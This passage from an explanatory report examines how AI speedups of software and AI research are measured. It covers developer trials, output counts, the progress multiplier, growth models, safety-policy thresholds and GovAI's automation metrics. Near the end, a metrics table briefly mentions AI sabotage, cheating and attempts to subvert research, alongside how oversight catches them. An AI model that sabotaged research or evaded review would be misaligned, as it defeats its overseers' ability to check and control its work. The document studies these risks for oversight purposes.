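| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
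| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

AI made these developers slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they knew fairly well which ones would be long, but they misjudged how AI affected that time. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

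On tasks where developers in METR's trial could use AI, they worked more slowly but wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the task to take. A manager who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

The result was always narrow because the projects were old, averaged over a million lines of code, and had high standards for accepting changes. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might well help on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The result is now also out of date, because the tools have changed a great deal since early 2025.

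METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. For the returning developers, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, a speedup of about 1.2x, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. At face value, these figures suggest a small gain that might be zero, but METR calls its data only very weak evidence for how much AI's effect has grown.

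The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would randomly bar them from using it on half their tasks, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

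Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If she submits only the nine, the trial finds no speedup. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 38 hours to 20, a speedup of 1.9x. That figure is right only if she would have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI. If she would have dropped it, AI has given her an extra result but saved her no time. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low because developers left out tasks like the tenth, but that this affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

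Time has also become harder to record. A developer may set an AI agent to work, spend the next two hours on something else and come back to check the result. She could reasonably report the two hours, the 15 minutes she spent on instructions and checking, or something in between. These give very different speedups, and the right choice depends on whether the question is about her labour or how soon the work is done.

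METR is considering several changes, including shorter trials with better pay and the same fixed tasks for everybody. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them holding back particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part. METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, which don't require anybody to give up AI.

### Counting output: pull requests and lines of code

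In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company announced a goal of doubling engineers' productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months by adopting AI. The company gave He and colleagues its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing when each developer used AI tools.

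By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. That is 2.09 times the baseline, but the same company and period produce several other figures:

| Figure | What He and colleagues compared |
|---|---|
| 3.1x | All pull requests at the company, with the early-2025 total |
| 2.31x | Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers with none that month |
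| 2.09x | Pull requests opened per active developer |
| 1.72x | Each developer with their own earlier rate, allowing for one general shift after the announcement |
| 1.46x | Each developer with their own earlier rate, allowing for anything that affected all colleagues in a given month |

The figures differ mostly in their counterfactual. The 2.09x uses early 2025 as the baseline without AI, so it counts every other change at the company since then as an effect of AI. The 1.46x includes only what AI users gained beyond colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed that month. He et al. prefer it as the more cautious estimate, but it may be too cautious, because if better AI models help everybody in the same month, the method attributes that gain to the month rather than to AI. Two stricter methods, which averaged the effect over all the months since each developer started using AI, gave results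 equivalent to about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither of which was statistically significant by the usual standard.

Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much, so the size of its effect remains uncertain. The timing suggests that AI had some effect. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew to roughly 2x after nine months of use. A study that lasted a few weeks would have found only the 12% gain. The gain was much larger in newer repositories (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which fits the poor results in METR's trial on old projects.

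He and colleagues found that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks give good reason to think that developers did more work, but none of them measures what the added code accomplished.

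The increase in pull requests also had effects that the count didn't include. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5x while pull requests grew 3.1x, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Developers didn't have to undo more of their changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, wouldn't show up that soon. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year, while output per developer rose about 1.7x. Productivity per hour of labour rose a good deal, but the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

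Counting lines of code gives an even larger figure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic cautions that lines measure quantity over quality, and that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward people for lines written, which makes deliberate inflation less likely. But AI can write longer code for the same job without anyone meaning to inflate the count, as the 47% in METR's trial suggests. The employees' own median estimate was 4x, half the figure from lines of code.

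### From code to finished software

MIT economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that his team was hearing of developers who could do in minutes what used to take an entire day. He and his co-authors wanted to know how much of that gain remains once the software is finished. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

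The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request. The table below shows the combined effect of all three at each stage of production.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
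| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The 2.8x for commits is the 180% increase in coding activity quoted in headlines, and the 1.3x is the 30% increase in releases. Both figures are for the same tools. The figure in the first row, if reported as "the speedup", would be 13 times as large as the figure in the last row.

The 180% needs some care even as a measure of coding. It is the sum of separate estimates for the three generations (36%, 109% and 34%), and the people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 weren't the same group as those who adopted agents in 2025. It is also an average of individual percentages, so occasional contributors count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The weighting matters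 here because agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. In the model, if AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

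(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the previous one grows by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is one half, even an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. This ceiling is lower than the researcher's 2x under Amdahl's law because she could move her saved hours to judgement, while the model keeps human effort at the later stages fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would shift some effort, so the model overstates the bottlenecks.

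The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for code. It includes only developers who had published releases before adopting the tools, and it varies between tools, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex. Agents that work alone add nothing to the total because they can't publish releases. The number of releases is also a crude measure because it misses the gain if AI lets a team put more improvements into each version.

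Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring value by looking at app use in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have increased since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. More of them fail to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people take time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. By this measure, the growth factor for finished results of value has been about 1x so far, or roughly no increase. This figure may be too low for an AI company, whose research code is mostly internal and doesn't have to win customers, and the study doesn't cover internal software.

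### What to ask of a speedup figure

A reader can sort out most of these differences by asking what the figure is a ratio of, which tasks it covers, and what counterfactual it uses.

| Figure | A ratio of what? | On which tasks? | Against what counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84x (Becker and colleagues) | Time per task | Bugs and features in mature open-source projects, most under a few hours | Similar tasks that a coin flip assigned to no AI |
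| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | Employees' estimates of their own output | Projects they would have worked on anyway | Themselves without AI, as they imagine it |
| 2.09x (He and colleagues) | Pull requests per active developer | Whatever the developers chose to do | The same company in early 2025 |
| 8x (Anthropic) | Lines merged per engineer per day | All merged code | The same company in 2024 |
| 1.3x (Demirer and colleagues) | Releases per developer | Public projects | Similar developers a year earlier |

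Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude achieved a speedup of about 52x on a standard test, which measures how much faster Claude can make a small AI training program run. The figure does not measure how much faster researchers work, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

For the second question, it is most useful to know whether the speedup was measured on tasks people did before AI or on tasks they do now. A figure for the old tasks probably understates the gain in value, and one for the new tasks probably overstates it, sometimes as badly as the 400 months of test writing. With both figures, a reader can at least put limits on the answer.

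The counterfactual is the easiest part of a speedup figure to leave vague. Anthropic's article gives the baseline for its 8x as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another, which differ because output was already rising in 2025. The meaning of "without AI" can also change over time. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people who have relied on AI for a year have become slower at working by hand, a trial that takes it away will find a larger speedup even if the AI hasn't improved.

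## The AI research progress multiplier

The speedup figures in the previous section compare tasks, workloads or counts of output. The progress multiplier applies the same kind of ratio to a whole research effort. Forecasters popularised the idea, and Anthropic's safety rules include a version of it.

### The definition in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the calculations for the scenario's last nine months and defines the multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with the latest AI improves the company's algorithms as much as five weeks without any AI newer than 2024 would.

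The comparison counts only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI, so neither version of the company may train noticeably larger models. The version without AI may still run experiments on AI systems and use them to generate training data, but it may not use them to choose experiments or write the code. It also has as many employees as past hiring trends would predict. That may be more than the company's actual staff, since a company whose agents write all the code might have stopped hiring, so the multiplier doesn't measure what the actual staff could do alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that these conditions seem inelegant, and they invite improvements.

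They gave a multiplier to each of four milestones. The times in the table are medians.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone with only humans doing research | Time with AI doing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, much faster and in many copies | 5x | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, much faster and in many copies | 25x | 19 years | 0.3 years |
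| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research far beyond the best human's | 250x | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000x | | |

Four years of human research would take about ten months at 5x and two months at 25x. The multiplier climbs from 5x to 25x during this step, so the simulated median is 0.3 years. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had chosen 2x and 10x, the step would have taken two and a half times as long.

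They reached the 5x by assuming that AI speeds up coding about 100 times, then asking what a company could do if writing code took almost no time. It could put all its computing power behind its best project for a while (a gain of 1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2x to 2x) and test more variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x). They took off up to 20% because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gives 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x and called "just a guess".

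Some evidence suggests that multiplying guesses in this way overestimates the speedup. The same method gave 417x for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. In an earlier survey by other researchers, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they expected overall progress to speed up about 5x on average, but multiplying their separate estimates for each cause gave about 14x.

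Kokotajlo and Lifland took the 25x partly from that direct answer. They doubled it, because about half of AI progress comes from training with more computing power and the survey had asked about all progress. Then they multiplied by 2.5 because every AI copy would be as good as the best researcher. The 250x relies on answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer implied that a company of its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones, counting only their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which multiplies the 25x by about 10. Multiplying again by roughly 8 gives 2,000x.

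The multiplier's definition fails if an AI makes a discovery that people would never have made. No number of weeks without AI would be equivalent, so the multiplier would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem and aren't sure how to handle it.

### Revisions since 2025

In December 2025 the same forecasters and their colleagues replaced this calculation with the AI Futures Model. It calculates the speedup from coding labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Their median date for the full automation of coding moved roughly three to five years later, largely because they expected smaller speedups before that point. They said improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

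A mid-2026 update added a method that starts from AI's current coding speedup and estimates when it will reach the level of full automation. Each author weights this method against two others. The update also estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

An earlier scorecard, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that revenue had grown slightly faster than the scenario predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research less than predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts called this speedup the most important component of the forecast and reported that it was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted.

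Both forecasters replied in the comments. Lifland wrote that nobody can observe this quantity directly, so the figure is "more of an educated guess". He and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, when the scenario begins, but had scored progress against the old estimate. Kokotajlo said the slope was similar to what they had expected and the whole line had shifted down.

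A hypothetical example shows how a score can fall that low. Suppose the forecasters first thought that AI sped up research 1.2x at the start and would speed it up 1.5x ten months later. They then revise the starting figure to 0.95x and put the current one at 1.25x. The rise is 0.3, as forecast, but measured from the old starting point it is only 0.05, or 17% of the forecast rise. The current level is 83% of the forecast level. Lifland also wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a much milder miss, but the rest of his reply treats the score as low.

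The forecasters revised the baseline because a METR trial published after AI 2027 found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. When a reader pointed out that Anthropic's staff reported speedups ranging from 30% to 700%, the AI Futures Project replied that it really wished it had better estimates.

### From research labour to progress

Even a company that knew exactly how much labour AI added would still need to convert it into progress. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and a production function describes how the two combine. If both count equally and both start at 1, then

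progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This has the same form as the model Demirer and colleagues used for software releases. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute.

If AI does the work of nine extra researchers for every one the company employs, labour rises from 1 to 10 while compute stays at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, √(labour × compute), and progress rises by a factor of √10, or 3.16. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and progress rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 10 + ½), or 1.82. At that σ, even unlimited labour could not more than double progress, because the labour term would shrink to zero and leave 1 ÷ ½.

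| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21x | 1.26x | 1.26x | 1.26x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.16x | 10x | none |
| 2 | 1.46x | 4.33x | 30x | none |

The gap between the rows is small when labour doubles but large when it rises a hundredfold. A company that doubled its research staff last year might not have been able to tell whether its gain was 1.33x or 1.41x, but whether a large AI workforce hits a ceiling at 2x or reaches 10x depends on which is right.

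In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that the existing attempt to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute in AI research is inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish a 1.33-fold increase in progress from a 1.41-fold one, so the survey would need to ask about much larger changes in researchers and compute.

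Equal weights are also an assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that losing 90% of their compute would cut their speed to 60%. They lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the 40% figure implies a weight of 0.6 on labour. Making everybody 30 times faster would then speed up progress about 7.7x, close to the 7x they used as one step towards the 25x. The polled 60% would have given 14x.

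### The case for a multiplier

The multiplier is measured in months of progress per month. A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes three months' worth of progress every month, which people can understand without learning a scoring system.

This unit also avoids part of the weighting problem that affects composite scores. Suppose a model's score on some index rises from 150 to 160 in six months, and the same rise would have taken a year without AI, so the multiplier is 2. Squaring every score or taking its logarithm wouldn't change these times, so the multiplier would still be 2. It depends on which capabilities the index covers and how it ranks models, but not on the scale of its scores.

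Forecasters can hardly work without such a number, because to turn an amount of research into a date, they need to know how fast the research goes. The forecast in AI 2027 relies entirely on human-only years and multipliers, and its authors' median moved by years when they changed how they modelled the speedup.

A policy that takes effect when AI "dramatically" speeds up research also needs a single number to compare with a threshold. If agents write more code while experiments take longer and test scores rise at the usual rate, nobody can tell whether the company has crossed the threshold unless someone has decided how to combine the three measures.

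### Four objections

Nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. METR could randomise tasks because a developer has many of them, but a company has only one research programme. Without AI, its staff would also have practised different skills and perhaps hired different colleagues. A defender of the multiplier can answer that most claims about causes face this difficulty, and that a company could run trials on parts of its research, such as the randomised teams that Cunningham and colleagues propose. These trials could rule out extreme values, but they would be expensive and would measure a team over weeks, while the multiplier describes a company over a year.

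Computing power grows at the same time as AI's help. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose compute doubles in the same year that AI multiplies labour by ten. Progress becomes 3.33 times as fast. More compute alone would have made it 1.33 times as fast, so the multiplier is 2.5, but comparing the two years would give 3.33. The multiplier is also higher than the earlier 1.82 because the extra compute eases the bottleneck. The definition in AI 2027 avoids this problem by holding compute almost constant, but it therefore describes a company unlike any real one.

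AI labour also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Unless total compute grows to match, running agents leaves fewer chips for experiments, and a multiplier that leaves out the compute agents use will be too high.

The effects also arrive late. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in January, but better research takes six months to reach a finished model. Measuring that year's released models would show six months at the old rate and six at twice that rate, for an average of 1.5x. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related argument using a model in which research improvements either grow or fade from one development cycle to the next. The improvements can start growing before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even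 when they are not growing. A company can get an earlier figure by estimating the gain in labour and putting it through a production function, but that figure is subject to the uncertainty about substitution.

Finally, the multiplier requires a measure of progress, usually a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from models' results on many tests. Expressing progress in units of time removes the problem of scale, but the result still depends on which tests are chosen. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI may accelerate the narrow kind first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. A company could then truthfully report a multiplier of 4 on coding tests while its models improved at the usual rate at most other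 work. It could publish a separate multiplier for each kind of capability, but that would lose some of the appeal of a single figure.

### Asking staff

The easiest way to estimate the multiplier is to ask the people who do the research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies faults in that survey, most of which would also affect a survey about speed.

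The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

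The survey's wording also favored answers that implied less risk. Its title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR listed that miscount as a significant issue in its original review, the version it asks people to read. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because it had tested the model itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

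Even a perfect survey on this question wouldn't have produced a multiplier, because the question was about replacing a person. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research. Progress might then speed up enormously without AI being able to replace any researcher.

METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their speed. If so, the other groups' answers are probably too high. The upward trend is easier to believe than the level, since a constant bias would affect every year alike. But respondents made all three estimates at one sitting and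 might simply have expected the values to rise.

Even accurate survey answers describe only labour, which is one input to progress. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR last autumn that it made them about 12 times as productive. With equal weights on labour and compute, fixed compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1, this would make algorithmic progress √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If the other half of progress comes from larger training runs that continue at their old pace, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR's measured 1.9x lies between the two, so it is consistent with the 12x answer, but an exaggerated answer and a higher elasticity would fit equally well.

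### Looking for breaks in the trend

Plotting capability scores against time and looking for a change in slope also gives an estimate, one that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If scores used to rise by 14 points a year and now rise by 28, progress is twice as fast. METR got its 1.9x figure from this kind of comparison.

Anthropic has tracked its own models' progress with its own capabilities index. Eight of them, up to Opus 4.6, fell close to a line that rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above the line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the line, within the normal range of error, but because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, its result was little evidence about progress at the leading edge.

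The size of the break depends on how long the gain is assumed to have taken. If the extra 5.8 points built up over six months, the slope was 1.85 times the old one, and if they built up over a year, it was 1.43 times. Only one model is above the line, so the data can't show which is right without several more models.

Finding the cause of the break is harder. Anthropic interviewed the people who worked on Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. If that is correct, anyone who used the break to measure AI's contribution would have reported a multiplier of 1.4 or more when the true one was close to 1. Conversely, if ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed, AI might have helped considerably even if the trend stayed steady.

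### Growth models

Economists who study growth have long asked whether new ideas make further ideas easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues apply these economists' methods to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if a company stops adding staff and computing power. A multiplier of 2 isn't enough to determine whether this will happen, because it may stay at 2 while further improvements become harder to find. For progress to keep speeding up, the multiplier has to rise fast enough as AI improves to outweigh that growing difficulty.

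Their condition follows a loop, which with their estimates works like this:

1. A company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, so it needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. If it spends the saving on training a better model, the score rises by about 4.5 ECI points.
2. Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage.
3. Doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of the algorithms again.

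The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points from the first step double research effort in the third, which requires effort to rise roughly 15% per point. At 9% per point, the same 4.5 points would raise effort by only about 47%. The resulting algorithms would add about 2.5 points, the next round would add less, and the effect would fade.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the current figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown any clear gain from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported working 4 times as fast, and a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, comes to about 4x. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a speedup of roughly 10x over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, which strengthens their conclusion that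 the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. They describe the calculation as rough, and the staff were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The average may hide a recent rise. If research productivity grew only 1.3x over the first eight of those points and reached 4x by the end of the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

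The 15% threshold depends on how much progress research produces. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, and replacing the 3x figure with those, while keeping everything else the same, changes the threshold considerably.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
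|---|---|
| 2.5x | 18% |
| 3x | 15% |
| 10x | 7% |

With the 10x estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. The table shows that the finding could reverse without any change in what staff report, but it can't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because different people obtained the estimates in different ways.

Research spending gives another way to estimate the same quantity, and by this method the threshold looks further away. In the model, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, multiplied by a number that measures how well a better AI model can substitute for more copies of a worse one. An older study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending before the gain reached 15%. No company has published the share of its research spending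 that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for it, along with the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no multiplier by that name, but its threshold for automated research requires a similar judgment. The wording has changed several times. An older version covered AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines larger training runs with better algorithms. Anthropic later defined "dramatic" as two years of growth in one, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that rate at about 35x a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000x in a single year.

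Version 3 of the policy, published in early 2026, replaced this with AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic then learned that some readers took this to mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, while others took it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarifies that it means the overall rate.

The two readings give very different results. Suppose again that half of progress comes from larger training runs, which continue at their old pace. Doubling overall progress would then require algorithmic progress to be three times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas example with fixed compute, that takes nine times as much research labour, and at an elasticity of 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by 1.41x and overall progress by only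 about 1.2x.

The current rule uses Anthropic's fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which sets a higher bar than an average would if progress had already sped up for other reasons. If an index rose 8 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024 and 14 points a year at its fastest, a company could exceed twice the average, 16 points, with little help from AI, but twice the fastest rate would be 28. The rule also requires AI to be the plausible cause, so a jump like that of Mythos Preview wouldn't count if Anthropic was right to credit its staff.

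GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety work it intends to complete. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and didn't cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By the autumn, when Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon cross it, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x extended both below and above the threshold.

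## Dashboards of metrics for AI research automation

A progress multiplier depends on an estimate of how fast a company would have moved without AI. Companies can avoid making that estimate by publishing only what they can count or survey, such as how long their agents run and how often the agents succeed, and leaving readers to weigh the results. Researchers led by GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, proposed 14 such metrics in March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar figures about their own research that September, within two weeks of each other.

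### Fourteen metrics from GovAI

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want to track how much of the research AI carries out, AI progress, and oversight. Progress covers both the overall pace and whether safety research keeps up with research that makes models more capable. Oversight means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI's work for errors.

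Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap. An agent that writes a researcher's code frees her to check more of it, but ten agents may write more than she can read. A company in a hurry may also not use its reviewers, even if it has enough of them.

The 14 metrics fall into four groups by data source. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from records of daily work, and organisational metrics from staffing, budgets and rules.

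| Group | Metric | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's results on tests of research skills | Extent, progress |
| Experimental | AI alone against humans alone and mixed teams | Extent, progress, oversight |
| Experimental | Share of planted sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Oversight |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Oversight |
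| Experimental | Compute efficiency improvements | Extent, progress |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity gains | Extent, progress, oversight |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Extent, oversight |
| Operational | Share of AI-produced work with defects | Oversight |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research | Oversight |
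| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight |
| Organisational | How the company divides compute among activities | Extent |
| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | Extent |
| Organisational | Lists of what AI may do without human approval | Extent, oversight |

Ten of the 14 metrics bear on oversight and five on progress, with some overlap, so a regulator who had them all would learn more about whether people still control the research than about how fast it is moving.

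Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring speed. A company picks a fixed level of performance, such as a score on a coding test, and calculates how much less computing power it needs to reach that level than it did a year earlier. Chan and colleagues would like separate figures for training models and for running them. They state the metric as a yearly percentage reduction, which makes large gains look alike. A company whose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year needs 67% less compute. If its progress doubled in speed, they would become nine times as efficient in a year, but the reduction would only rise to 89%. The metric also includes gains people would have made without AI, so a large and lasting rise is only a hint of automation.

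Chan and colleagues suggest software that automatically records how researchers divide their hours among activities. They nickname it "AI-powered Toggl", after a commercial time-tracking app. The records would show how AI has changed the way researchers spend their time, which is useful evidence of how much they have gained. They would also show whether checking keeps up with output. If a team's agents produce three times as many changes and its members spend 1.5 times as many hours reviewing them, each change gets half as much review time as before. But the software can't distinguish careful reading from an open window, and it would have to monitor individuals all day, which Chan and colleagues recognise as a privacy problem.

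The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power instead of people. Economists would expect it to rise as machines replace labour, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on compute, of which $0.6 billion runs its internal agents. Its capital share is 75%, and agents account for 15% of all research spending. If it then spends another $6 billion on a larger training run, the capital share rises to 90% while the agents' share of research spending falls to 6%. You could see that the rise didn't come from automation only from the metric on how the company divides its compute. Multiplying the capital share by the agents' share of compute gives the agents' share of research spending, which Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to publish.

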